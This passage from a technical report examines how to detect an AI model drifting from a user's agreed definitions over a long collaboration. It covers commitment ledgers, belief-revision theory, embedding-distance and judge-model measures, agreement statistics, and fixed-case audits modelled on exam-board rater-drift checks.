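Even with retries, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 93% on turn 1 to 40% on turn 10. Kawada attributes this to the growing number of rules, and simple arithmetic supports him. The problems add about 1.7 rules per turn, or about 17 by turn 10. If a model kept each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would satisfy all of them on

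$$0.95^{1.7} \approx 92\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.95^{17} \approx 42\%$$

of first and tenth turns. The fall is therefore compatible with a model that follows any single rule as reliably at the end as at the start, without any forgetting. One broken rule can still ruin a schedule, but an evaluator should report the pass rate for each rule as well as for the whole output.

### When the user changes her mind

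DRIFT-Bench's ledger can only grow. If $\widehat{\mathcal{C}}_t$ is the set of newly extracted constraints, the update is

$$L_t = L_{t-1} \cup \text{Dedup}(\widehat{\mathcal{C}}_t)$$

where $\text{Dedup}$ removes duplicates. This works for users who never change their minds. But when the analyst replaces 90 days with 30, the ledger contains both numbers, and every later report counts as a contradiction, including the correct ones.

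Retrying wouldn't fix this. Each retry goes back to the previous ledger, which still contains the 90-day rule, and extracts the new rules again. The alarm can stop only if the extractor misses the 30-day rule, and then the software has lost the analyst's revision. The minimal unsatisfiable subset would still be useful for forming a question to her, because it would contain just the two conflicting periods.

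The subset test can detect a withdrawal by comparing two lists, but the ledger also needs a way to carry one out. Philosophers of argument have studied this since the 1970s, when Charles Hamblin described dialogue using commitment stores, which are records of what each speaker has committed to. Douglas Walton asks whether a commitment is a state of mind or something to infer from what a person says and does, and attributes the second view to Hamblin. That view suits an evaluator, who has to infer the analyst's commitments from her messages.

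*Risk Agoras* (2013), which follows Hamblin and a 1995 book by Walton and Erik Krabbe, gives each participant a separate store of commitments. Retracting a commitment removes it only from that participant's store. *The problem of retraction in critical discussion* (Krabbe, 2001) bases the rules for retraction on the type of dialogue and the type of commitment, and treats assertions differently from mere concessions. The analyst asserted the 90-day rule. If she answers "fine" to a long message that mentions refunds, she has at most conceded the point about refunds, and that concession should be much easier to retract than the 90-day rule.

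A language model can maintain such stores. The system in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) adds a speaker's claims and concessions and removes retracted ones, using a model to judge whether differently worded statements mean the same thing. It discards a new claim if the store already implies it, so it could miss a change to a definition. For example, if the store contains "active customers bought something in the last 30 days", this implies that they bought something in the last 90, so the system could discard the analyst's switch back to 90 days as redundant. Storing the rule as "active customers are all and only those who bought something in the last 30 days" would prevent this.

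If she says "forget the 30 days", the right response is also unclear. Removing the entry would leave the definition without a time limit. Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues treat a retraction as a proposal to return the common ground to an earlier state, which would bring back the 90 days. The software should ask which she means, and it can offer her the old rule only if it has kept a history.

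### Revising one rule without losing the rest

The theory of belief revision addresses what else has to change when a new statement conflicts with old ones. The dominant version, AGM, takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three operations on a set of beliefs $K$, which contains everything that follows from it. Expansion, $K + p$, adds a sentence $p$. Contraction, $K \div p$, removes enough that $p$ no longer follows. Revision, $K * p$, adds $p$ and keeps the set consistent, and the Levi identity defines it in terms of the other two:

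$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

For the analyst's change in week three, $p$ is "the period is 30 days". The ledger implies $\neg p$ because it lists the period as 90 days, so the 90-day rule must be removed before the new one is added. For her gift-card ruling in week two, nothing in the ledger implies that redemptions count, so the first step removes nothing and the revision is just an expansion. This closely matches the earlier distinction between refinement and revision. It also catches the £20 minimum spend that the subset test missed.

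Logic often doesn't determine which old rule to drop. If the user in the meeting example really needs the review in slot 3, she can drop either the order of the meetings or planning's place in slot 2. AGM's main method of contraction selects the best possible results and keeps only what they have in common. If the two results are equally good, the method keeps neither rule intact. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by value and giving up the least valuable first. Here the user decides the ranking, so the software should ask her which rule matters more.

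A disputed principle called Recovery shows why a ledger shouldn't restore too much. It requires that removing a belief and then adding it back brings back everything lost in between:

$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$$

Suppose the analyst drops all time limits, then decides there should be some limit after all. Her old 30-day rule implied that there was a limit, so Recovery would restore the 30 days, although she may now want 60.

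The usual alternative to a full belief set is a belief base, which contains only what someone put there. Its consequences are worked out when needed. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the choice between the two as important for practical systems. Recovery doesn't hold in general for bases. A base also suits an evaluator better, because each entry can correspond to something the analyst wrote.

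### Keeping a record of withdrawn rules

Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, describes a ledger that never deletes an entry. When a user withdraws a rule, the ledger marks its entry with a "tombstone", which ends the obligation. Each entry has a small program that tests whether an output follows that entry's rule.

Such tests can find rules that a model keeps following after the user withdraws them. Zhu told models to include extra helper functions in a program, withdrew one of the requests, and then asked for the code. Qwen3-8B still wrote the withdrawn function in 1.1% of programs when there were two requests and in 40.3% when there were eight. The stronger models never did. When the software gave Qwen3-8B a fresh specification that listed only the rules still in force, the rate was about 19 percentage points lower than with a method that checked and retried without a ledger.

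The evidence conflicts on whether to tell the model which rules have been withdrawn. In Zhu's tests, a one-sentence note about the withdrawal gave about a third of the benefit of the fresh specification. But when Varshney and Yadav gave an untrained Llama-3.1-8B a ledger that listed withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, it followed 38.0% of them, compared with 13.0% without a ledger and 14.8% with a list of active rules only. The two studies used different models, tasks and wording, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. With small models, it is safer to keep withdrawn rules in the evaluator's record and out of the prompt.

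The same experiments are evidence against having an untrained model write its own ledger. When Varshney and Yadav asked Llama-3.1-8B to write one before each reply, its list was completely right on 0.3% of turns, and the share of active rules it followed fell from 79% to 59%. Larger models would probably do better, but software can also maintain the list.

### Where each entry came from

AGM's Success postulate requires a revision to accept any new sentence. That is reasonable when the analyst changes her own definition. If the ledger also applied it to the assistant's statements, "active customers are those who logged in" would replace her rule just as her own message would.

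Kawada's extractor carries some of this risk because it reads the assistant's answer along with the user's message. Its instructions limit it to rules from the user's latest turn, but this only works if the model follows them correctly. If it stores the assistant's mistaken interpretation instead, later outputs that follow that interpretation will pass the check.

Each entry therefore needs a source. The analyst's ledger at the end of week four might look like this:

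| Entry | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "Anyone who bought something in the last 90 days" | Analyst, week 1 | In force, except that week 3 replaced the 90 days |
| Gift-card redemptions don't count | Analyst, week 2 | In force |
| Use 30 days instead of 90 | Analyst, week 3 | In force |
| Refunded orders count | Assistant's query, week 4 | Assumed, not yet confirmed |

The checker should fail an output only if it breaks one of the analyst's rules in force. An output that relies on the assumption about refunds should produce a question for her. If she accepts the assumption, the ledger should record her decision as a new entry and keep the original source.

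Wang, Pneg and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents*, store each requirement in the exact words of the instruction. Their system also records which requirement each of the agent's actions was meant to serve. If that link is missing or ambiguous, the system leaves the action unassigned rather than guessing from similar wording. In the analyst's case, it wouldn't treat a login filter as something her message asked for just because both mention "active".

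The system raised GPT-5.6 Luna's average success on three sets of tasks from 44.5% to 50.2%. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it scored 62.7% on one of the three sets, below the 68.2% of a simpler method. These results don't show how much the source links helped, because they measure whether agents finished their tasks, and the system also changed how agents retrieved information. A link also doesn't prove that an action met the requirement.

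A rule's wording doesn't always explain what the rule is for. In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) propose recording users' goals alongside their requests and linking each goal to the broader one it serves. The record would separate what the user said from what the system proposed, distinguish inferred goals from endorsed ones, and keep a history of changes. In the analyst's ledger, an entry from week one could link the definition to her goal of tracking how many people are buying. An evaluator could then judge the switch to logins against a goal the analyst had stated beforehand.

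This is a proposal, and Molinaro and colleagues report no test of it. They warn that an employer could use such a record to monitor staff, which might make people less willing to state their real goals.

### Rules the extractor misses or a solver can't test

An extractor can add a rule the user never gave, or miss one she did. An added rule sometimes conflicts with others, which exposes the error. Kawada attributes Qwen3-32B's 212 unsatisfiable-ledger alarms to its overeager extraction. A missed rule produces no conflict, so outputs that break it pass the check. The extractor in the compaction study captured between 90% and 95% of constraints. If an extractor captured each rule 93% of the time, independently, a ledger of 12 rules would be complete in $0.93^{12} \approx 42\%$ of projects. The analyst can catch some of these gaps by reading the ledger once, which takes far less time than rereading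 the conversation.

The formal version of a rule can be wrong too. In one of Kawada's seating transcripts, the paper attributes a failure to Ruby in seat 5 being next to Frank in seat 1, but those seats are three places apart at a round table for seven. The solver may have rejected the answer for another reason, but an evaluator should read the rule behind a failure before accepting the result.

DRIFT-Bench makes extraction easier by allowing only a fixed set of rule types, such as one event coming before another. Parts of the analyst's definition are just as exact. If $d$ is her definition and $q$ is the assistant's query, an evaluator can ask a solver for any possible customer $x$ whom her rules already decide and for whom

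$$d(x) \neq q(x)$$

For the week-five query, the solver could return a customer who logged in yesterday but last bought something 200 days ago. It would find this mismatch even if the shop's records contained no such customer, whereas a check on a sample of real customers would miss it. If the solver proves that no possible customer produces a mismatch, the query and the definition agree on every decided case.

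A solver can't do this for "leave out customers who aren't really active" until someone decides what "really" means. Kawada suggests that for commitments in everyday language, a checker could test whether an output follows from or conflicts with a commitment. He expects satisfiable drift to dominate in everyday language too, but he tested only formal puzzles.

Turning a vague rule into a precise one can also introduce the drift that the ledger is supposed to detect. If the extractor stores "recent buyers" as "bought in the last 30 days", it has chosen the number itself, and every later check will enforce that choice as if the analyst had made it. The ledger should keep her exact words as one entry and the 30-day reading as another, marked as the software's assumption. Until she confirms that reading, the checker can fail a report that includes someone who has never bought anything, but it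 should leave undecided whether a customer who last bought 45 days ago belongs.

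## Measuring change with text similarity and judge models

A solver can compare the analyst's definition with a query because both are exact, but it can't check whether the report still serves its original purpose or whether a loose phrase like "recent buyers" has gradually changed meaning. For agreements in ordinary prose, an evaluator can measure how much the text differs from the original, or have another language model label what changed.

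### From text to distance

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. A small language model called an encoder produces the list, and it is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. One common encoder produces 384 numbers whether the text is three words or a paragraph. No single number has a simple meaning such as "about money", so the lists are useful only when compared with each other.

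The usual comparison is cosine distance. For two lists $u$ and $v$,

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

where $u \cdot v$ is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$ if it is drawn as an arrow. The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. With lists of only two numbers, $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ give $24/(5 \times 5) = 0.96$, so the distance is 0.04. Many papers report the 0.96 instead and call it cosine similarity.

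To look for drift, the evaluator embeds every turn and plots its distance from the opening turn. Comparing each turn only with the one before it can miss slow movement. If each reply's embedding were rotated 10 degrees from the previous one in the same direction, neighbouring replies would all have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, but the tenth reply would be at right angles to the first.

### What the curves pick up

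In *CONVODRIFT*, Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate 15,727 conversations in which a user asks for a short text, such as an email or a tweet, and then for five edits meant to change its style but keep its meaning. In a sample of about 500 conversations, the replies stayed similar to one another.

| Comparison | Average similarity | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Each reply with the one before | 0.899 | 0.329 |
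| Each reply with the first | 0.890 | 0.238 |
| The last reply with the first | 0.852 | 0.442 |

The 0.890 average is probably too high. It covers 3,000 comparisons, which is the number that 500 conversations of six replies would give if each first reply were also compared with itself. A reply compared with itself always scores 1, and without those 500 comparisons the average would be about 0.868.

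Similarity also depended on the kind of text. The last reply's similarity to the first averaged 0.912 for business emails and 0.774 for quotations and greetings. An alarm triggered by similarity below 0.8 would go off for more than half of the quotations and greetings but probably for few of the emails, though the meaning was supposed to stay fixed in both.

In this dataset, "drift" means that the user asked for a different tone, which isn't a fault. The label can also miss a real fault, as one example conversation shows. The user asks for a tweet about recovery, then for a more formal version, then for a shorter and more direct one. The third reply drops the formal style and reuses the first reply's opening words, "Recovery isn't the finish line", and its hashtags. If the request for formality still applied, this is drift as this report defines it. But the dataset marks the turn as free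 of drift because the user didn't ask for a new tone. The distance from the opening probably fell too, because the third reply reused the first one's wording.

In longer conversations, the distance tends to grow. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. The debates kept moving away from the opening statement, while consecutive turns shared more and more of their wording. Ko and Geiping measured this overlap with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts have in the same order. The score levelled off at roughly 0.67 to 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models. Comparing only neighbouring replies could therefore make a conversation seem to be settling down while it was leaving its subject. These debates had no task to complete, so leaving the opening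 topic did not break any commitment.

Ko and Geiping also report that each model's debates end in a region of their own. Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they treat a ratio above 1 as a sign of separation when the ratio can't be less than 1. They divide the distance between two models' end points by one model's own spread, but that distance already includes the spread. Repeated runs did return to similar regions, though, so switching assistants halfway through a project may well change the text even if the definition stays the same.

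The user moves as well. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in Britain gave their opinion on whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then discussed it aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers measured each turn's distance from the first three turns of both speakers. Users moved further from this opening than the model did, so attributing all the movement to the assistant would have been wrong. Some of the difference may only reflect how people talk, since a turn like "yeah, I suppose" could be far from almost any opening.

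The study also compares distance with changes in participants' opinions. When the model argued that feminism hadn't gone far enough, opinions moved 0.96 points towards that view relative to the control group, on a scale from 0 to 10. When it argued the opposite, they moved 0.38 points towards the model's position. Yet the text stayed fairly close to the opening in the first case, where opinions changed more, and kept moving away in the second. This was an exploratory analysis of a few groups, so it doesn't establish a general rule.

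### Small edits and long elaborations

Suppose the analyst finally decides to exclude refunds, and the definition in her report becomes "An active customer bought something in the last 30 days, excluding refunds." In a later report, the assistant writes "including refunds" instead, reversing her decision by changing one word in twelve.

A very simple text vector, which just counts how often each word occurs, makes the effect easy to calculate. The two sentences share 11 of their 12 words, so their similarity is $11/12$ and the distance is 0.08. Now suppose the assistant keeps the definition and adds a page of faithful explanation containing 288 new words. If no word occurs twice, the similarity between the definition and the full page is

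$$\frac{12}{\sqrt{12 \times 300}} = 0.2$$

and the distance is 0.8. The explanation, which changes nothing, is nearly ten times as far from the definition as the reversal is.

The analyst's own switch from 90 days to 30 also replaces one word, so in a sentence of the same length it has the same distance as the unauthorised switch to "including", and no threshold can separate the two. When the query started counting logins in week five, the definition printed in the report didn't change, so its distance was zero.

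A modern encoder does more than count words, so its distances would differ. But it may also barely register a change from "including" to "excluding", because the two words appear in similar contexts and one word has little influence on a list of numbers representing a whole page. By default, the encoder in the voice study cuts off everything after roughly the first 256 words or word pieces. This matters little for short spoken turns, but in a long report the encoder would miss any change on the second page.

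Distance can also fail to detect real changes of meaning. In *Beyond frequency measures*, Liu, Gerdes and Deltorn (2026) compared scientific terms in paper titles and abstracts from 2010 and 2024 for astrophysics, and from 2010 and 2020 for language processing. They embedded every use of a term with its surrounding text, averaged the results for each year and measured the cosine distance between the averages. Experts separately judged which terms had changed meaning. The distances had almost no correlation with the experts' judgments (-0.019 in astrophysics and 0.024 in language processing). Experts thought that 2 of the 20 astrophysics terms with the largest distances had changed, while a random 20 would have included about 5.

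A statistic that also accounts for how much a term's use varies within each year did much better at the top of the list, where 15 of the 20 astrophysics terms had really changed. Over the whole list, its correlation with the experts' judgments was still only 0.13. A measure like this could help an evaluator choose what to read first, but a low score wouldn't show that a term had kept its meaning.

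*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, proposes combining distance with other evidence. Its Intent Drift Score merges semantic, structural and temporal signals into one number that software can update during the conversation. Computing time grows only in proportion to the conversation's length, so the score can cover a million tokens. On dialogue and planning benchmarks, it correlated above 0.82 with human ratings and detected drift earlier than word-overlap measures did.

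If that is an ordinary linear correlation, the score accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the ratings. Cosine distance did far worse with scientific terms, though the tasks are too different to compare directly. The strong correlation could come mostly from conversations where the difference between a user's revision and an assistant's drift was obvious, so it doesn't show that the score can separate the two.

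The score is also prefix-monotone, meaning it can't fall as the conversation gets longer. This suits an alarm, since an early fault still counts later. But if the assistant goes back to counting purchases in week six, the score remains as high as it was in week five, so the evaluator can't use it to check whether the correction worked.

### Shared words without a shared agreement

High similarity can also mislead, because agents may use similar words without ever having talked to each other. In the tangram games described earlier, Wang and colleagues created artificial pairs by splicing together rounds from different games. Both players had talked about the shape before, but never with each other, and GPT-5 agents still used much the same words. The spliced rounds involved the same shape at about the same point in the game and, where possible, had similar numbers of turns and the same outcome.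 The study covered 45 pairs of agents and 42 pairs of people from an existing collection of games.

Among people, the odds that a turn contained wording shared with the partner were nearly seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. Among agents, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both kinds of pair, so the agents would have appeared better aligned than the people on a raw similarity score.

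The agents' turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with 7 for people, so almost any turn was bound to contain a shared phrase. With real and artificial pairs of agents both near 100%, the figures could not have shown a real effect of shared history. When the researchers measured the amount of shared wording over the course of a game, real pairs of agents did have slightly more than artificial ones in the middle rounds.

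Effort, measured in turns per correct guess, gives clearer evidence. People needed 3.93 turns in their first 20 rounds and 2.56 over the whole session, while agents needed about two throughout. By this measure, the agents were efficient from the start but didn't improve. Their mistakes were concentrated in later rounds.

Zeng and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their basket game. Pairs of models reused at least 60% of the words from the previous round's descriptions, while their accuracy fell from 92% to 77%. Pairs of people reused more than half, and their accuracy rose. An evaluator who measured only word overlap would have thought both groups were doing well.

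How closely a description matches the thing described isn't a safe substitute either. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) had pairs of older models, including GPT-4.1, work out which photographs they had in common. The researchers embedded the descriptions and the pictures and found no relation between how closely the two matched and how many points a pair scored. People scored highest, with 16.6 points out of 18, even though their descriptions matched the pictures least closely. They described less and less as the game went on because their partners already knew what they meant.

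Even the points could be misleading. When both players happened to have the same correct answers, GPT-4.1 pairs scored 1.1 points more out of 6, while people scored less than 0.1 more. The models tended to copy guesses that their partner had revealed, which worked only when the answers were the same. A second assistant that reads the first one's report and agrees with its total may also be copying, so its agreement shouldn't reassure the analyst.

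She can still borrow the idea of an artificial pair. An evaluator could give this week's data to a new assistant that has never seen her project and ask for the same report. If the new assistant's wording matches last week's report as closely as the regular assistant's does, the similarity is not evidence that the regular assistant is following her definition.

### What a judge model needs

A judge model can recognise that "including refunds" reverses "excluding refunds", even if the two sentences have very similar embeddings. Whether it labels the change correctly depends on what else it is given. If it gets only the reports from weeks four and five, it will see the same definition with two different totals and may conclude that business has improved.

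| Missing from the judge's material | A change it may label wrongly |
|---|---|
| The analyst's commitments | The return to purchases in week six, which looks like a new definition beside the week-five report |
| The queries, or the customers they select | The switch to logins, because the printed definition stayed the same |
| Her messages before the change | Her move to 30 days, which looks like drift if nobody seems to have asked for it |
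| Her reaction afterwards | The assistant's choice about refunds, which is no longer a silent assumption if she later confirmed it |

The judge should answer several small questions instead of choosing a label. It can identify the commitment that the change affects, give an example of a customer whose status is different, and quote the message in which the analyst accepted the change. It should be allowed to answer that there is no such message. The evaluator can then work out the label from the earlier table of four outcomes and check each answer separately.

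A single overall score can hide a broken commitment. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) has a judge give each turn one rating from 1 to 5, based on how well the reply suits the user, how well it uses what the user has revealed, and how well it avoids breaking established commitments. The paper converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and averages them over the turns. If one reply in a 20-turn conversation got the lowest rating for abandoning the user's definition and the other 19 got the highest, the score would still be 95. A middling rating could also mean either a broken commitment or a dull reply.

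Judges are especially likely to miss quiet disagreement. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sarkar and others in which models read transcripts of people working together. The models recognised some signs of misunderstanding between the partners, especially clarifying questions, but often missed subtler ones. If the analyst writes "hm, higher than I expected" and moves on, a judge may well record that she accepted the report.

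The judge may also share the assistant's assumptions. If both models interpret "active user" as someone who has logged in, the judge will treat the login query as normal. Frantzi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge conversations with GPT-4o partly to reduce this risk, but some risk remains because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text.

Asking the same judge the same question again only tests its consistency, and a judge that always mistakes politeness for consent would pass that test. Kotalawala and colleagues asked four models which of two texts a person with a given communication style would prefer, putting each question to each model five times. On average, between 93% and 99% of the answers matched the model's most common one.

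### How far people and models agree

Raw agreement can make a poor judge look good. If 5 changes in 100 are drift, a judge that never reports drift agrees with a perfect evaluator 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. In this example both are 0.95, so kappa is 0.

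Frantzi and colleagues checked their judge model against a person's coding of 19 transcripts and found 92.1% agreement, averaged over the features coded. Some of those features appeared in nearly every conversation. For example, the judge labeled GPT-4o as reframing the user's point in 98% of all conversations, so always answering "yes" would have produced much the same result. High agreement on such a common feature gives little evidence of how well the judge would detect a rare one.

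In *CONVODRIFT*, Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.888 against the majority label from three annotators on whether a turn involved a change of tone. This is impressive, but the label depends mainly on whether the user asked for a change, which is obvious in a message like "Rewrite with a more casual, approachable tone". A judge should do similarly well with an equally explicit request such as "use 30 days instead of 90".

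Agreement is much lower when nobody announces the change. In the study of scientific terms, annotators labeled each term as outside the field, in the field with a stable meaning, or in the field with a changed meaning. For language-processing terms, kappa averaged 0.311 between people and ranged from 0.381 to 0.409 between one of the experts and three models.

These figures don't show that the models were better judges than the experts. They aren't strictly comparable, because the comparison between people covered fewer terms and used more detailed instructions. The three models also agreed more with one another, with an average kappa of 0.481, which could mean that they were all correct or that they had the same biases. Liu, Gerdes and Deltorn conclude that the models aren't reliable enough to replace human annotators. The annotators disagreed so much with one another that it isn't clear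 what a perfect score against any one of them would mean.

The astrophysics results show why overall agreement is a bad way to choose a judge.

| Model | Kappa with the expert | Changed terms it identified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.309 | 84.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.449 | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.481 | 46.6% |

Qwen3-32B had the best overall agreement, although it missed more than half of the changes. GPT-4.1-mini found most of them but correctly labeled only about 40% of the other terms. An evaluator looking for drift might still prefer GPT-4.1-mini if someone has time to check the false alarms.

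A judge model could produce many false alarms. Suppose a project contains 1,000 small changes, of which 20 are drift. A judge that catches 90% of the drift and wrongly flags 5% of the other changes would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

The analyst's case should be easier than the scientific terms in one respect, because she wrote down what "active" means. Astrophysicists had no agreed written definition of "dark matter" in 2010 that an annotator could compare with later papers. A judge with the analyst's definition and the query can look for a contradiction between them, without deciding in general whether a word has changed its meaning. This should improve agreement, though none of these studies tested it.

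### Very long transcripts

The successful checks on judges used short conversations. Those in *CONVODRIFT* had six turns, and the transcripts that Frantzi and colleagues coded by hand averaged about 1,350 words. Nobody seems to have published a similar check for a judge that has to find one changed definition in hundreds of turns.

A judge may well make more mistakes there, because it is also a language model and can miss an early commitment just as the assistant did. It may also skip part of the transcript and still return a confident label. Çögenli couldn't rule out such skipping with Gemini.

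An evaluator can test for this by planting changes in a copy of the transcript. For example, they could replace "excluding" with "including" near the beginning, middle and end, and see which replacements the judge finds. They can also plant a few revisions that the user clearly requested, to see whether the judge wrongly reports those as drift.

It is safer still to give the judge one change at a time, with the relevant ledger entries and surrounding messages. Someone has to find the changes first, and embedding distance is a poor tool for that. A diff tool, which highlights every difference between two versions of a file, would do better if the evaluator ran it each week on the query and the printed definition. It would highlight a single changed word in a report of any length, and in week five it would show the new login condition in the query even though the definition above the chart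 hadn't changed.

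## Auditing a collaboration with fixed test cases

A diff shows the analyst that her query has a new login condition, but not which customers meet it. A diff also needs exact text to compare, and many agreed terms, such as "loyal customer", exist only in the conversation. An evaluator can test these terms more directly with fixed test cases, which are examples chosen at the start. The evaluator records how the user classifies each example and later has the assistant classify the same ones.

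### Asking in a copy of the conversation

For "active customer", each case is a record of an invented shopper, such as someone who last bought something 60 days ago. The records give the time since the last purchase instead of a date, so nobody leaves the group merely because weeks have passed. The analyst marks each case as in, out or open. She should do this outside the chat, because an assistant that can find her answers in the transcript can repeat them even if its query would sort the shoppers differently.

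Weeks later, the evaluator copies the conversation, presents the cases in the copy and then deletes the copy. Presenting forty odd customers in the real conversation might remind the assistant of the rule and correct the fault before anyone had measured it. Developers can make the copy by sending the same history with a different last message. The copy may still have access to real tools, so the evaluator should disconnect them or point them at copied data.

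Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, used this procedure on 57 long sessions, most of them programming work, and tested 23 models on one of those sessions. To test whether assistants keep their usual impersonal manner, they asked 25 fixed questions, such as what the assistant's favourite programming language was, both after the real session and after meaningless filler of the same length. On a scale from 0 to 3 for sounding like an assistant, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler.

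Text from unrelated sessions shifted the answers by a similar amount, so nothing particular to that session's history caused the shift. Someone evaluating a definition can use the same control by putting the rule into an unrelated conversation of the same length. If the verdicts change there too, the analyst's project didn't cause the change.

*SPASM* (2026) also repeats fixed questions at set turns and compares the answers with ones collected before the conversation began. The questions are for models playing invented characters and cover things like the character's motivation. It measures change by embedding distance, which isn't needed in an audit that judges whether each case falls inside or outside a definition.

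If the evaluator asks "Is this customer active?", the assistant may only apply the definition printed in the report. To test the working definition, the evaluator should add the invented customers to a copy of the shop's data and have the assistant run its current query. The query will classify every customer as active or inactive, even where the agreed rules don't settle the matter, so the assistant should also list any customers whose status is still undecided.

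### How exam boards check their scorers

Exam boards have long had a similar problem. If this year's scorers are more lenient than last year's, students will seem to have improved. This change in how people apply a scoring standard is called rater drift, and boards look for it by having current scorers re-score old answers.

In the US National Assessment of Educational Progress, trained staff score students' written answers. When current scorers rescore answers from an earlier year, NCES, the government centre that publishes the assessment's technical rules, compares their agreement with the old scores to how often two scorers agreed with each other in that earlier year. For questions worth two or three points, the two rates should be within 8 percentage points. If the earlier scorers agreed on 90% of answers, the current ones should match the old scores on about 82% or more.

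The earlier disagreement is a noise floor, the amount of change to expect when the standard hasn't moved. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to models' confidence in their answers. One group of runs repeats the same question in five new conversations, and another follows the question with four neutral requests to elaborate. Variation in confidence counts as an effect of the longer exchange only if it exceeds the variation across the new conversations.

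The choice of old answers can also make a stable standard look like it has drifted. Suppose 90% of essays deserve a pass, and scorers in both years get one essay in ten wrong. In the first year they fail 18% of essays, half of them by mistake. If the board then re-scores 50 fails and 50 passes, the new scorers will pass about 25 of the old fails and fail only 5 or 6 of the old passes. The number of passes rises from 50 to about 70 even though the standard hasn't changed.

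*Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) showed that common statistics can mislead in this way when they ignore how the board selected the papers. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) compared two analyses and found that only the one that accounted for the selection was effective. An evaluator with 40 cases can reduce the problem by measuring the noise floor on those same 40, since the selection then affects both comparisons.

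An average can also hide drift. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes essay scoring that became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these changes amounted to less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide. Similarly, the count of active customers could stay the same even if some customers are wrongly included and others wrongly left out.

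The method also works on AI graders. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 2,377 student essays and compared an older model with a newer one five times. Severity changed in all five comparisons, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Re-scoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the changes, but detecting the smallest would have required about 100 essays. An essay score carries more information than an in-or-out verdict on a customer, so rechecking 20 customers would probably reveal less than re-scoring 20 essays.

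The analyst's provider may update the model halfway through the project, so if a verdict changes, the evaluator should also put the case to the current model in a new conversation with the same definition. If the new conversation also gives the changed verdict, the update probably caused the change. Sunkavalli also found that averaging repeated runs made a grader's scores more stable but not more accurate, so a verdict that an assistant gives consistently may still be wrong.

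### People change their categories too

The audit measures against the analyst's verdicts, which may shift too. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, studied people who label examples for a program to learn from. They use "concept evolution" to mean changes in a person's idea of the category as they label.

Saleema Amershi gave figures from this research in a 2016 talk, *Better Machine Learning Through Data*. Nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times and changed the label on about 37. For six of the nine, too many of the changes went in the same direction for random slips to be a good explanation.

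To address this, the researchers let people sort examples into named groups within each category and move a whole group at once. People who did this revised their labels more often and labelled more consistently. The analyst could group all her gift-card customers and settle every such case with one ruling.

Verdicts on borderline cases are the least reliable. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked people whether various things belonged to categories such as fruit, and asked again a month later. The answers that changed tended to be about borderline members. This is a good reason to let the analyst mark a case as open, since a forced verdict may well differ a month later.

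People's categories can also shift with what they have seen recently. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and at first half came from the blue end. For some students, the share from the blue end then fell in steps to 6%. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the other students' judgments stayed the same.

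The effect persisted in later studies when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to stay consistent, and offered $10 to the five most consistent participants. When blue dots became more common instead, the category narrowed. Levari and colleagues found the same widening with threatening faces and unethical research proposals.

These judgments had no written rule, so the effect is probably less of a risk for "bought something in the last 30 days" than for "loyal customer". If loyal customers become rare, the analyst may start to accept weaker examples, and telling her to be careful may not prevent it. Fixed cases would reveal the change because she would be judging the same shoppers as before.

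Language models may not behave this way. In a 2025 experiment reported in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network on a similar task and found the opposite. When one category became rare, the network recognised only 61% of its members and assigned the rest to the common category. The network wasn't a language model, so the result is only a reason not to assume that an assistant will make the human mistake.

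### Test sets that grow with the rules

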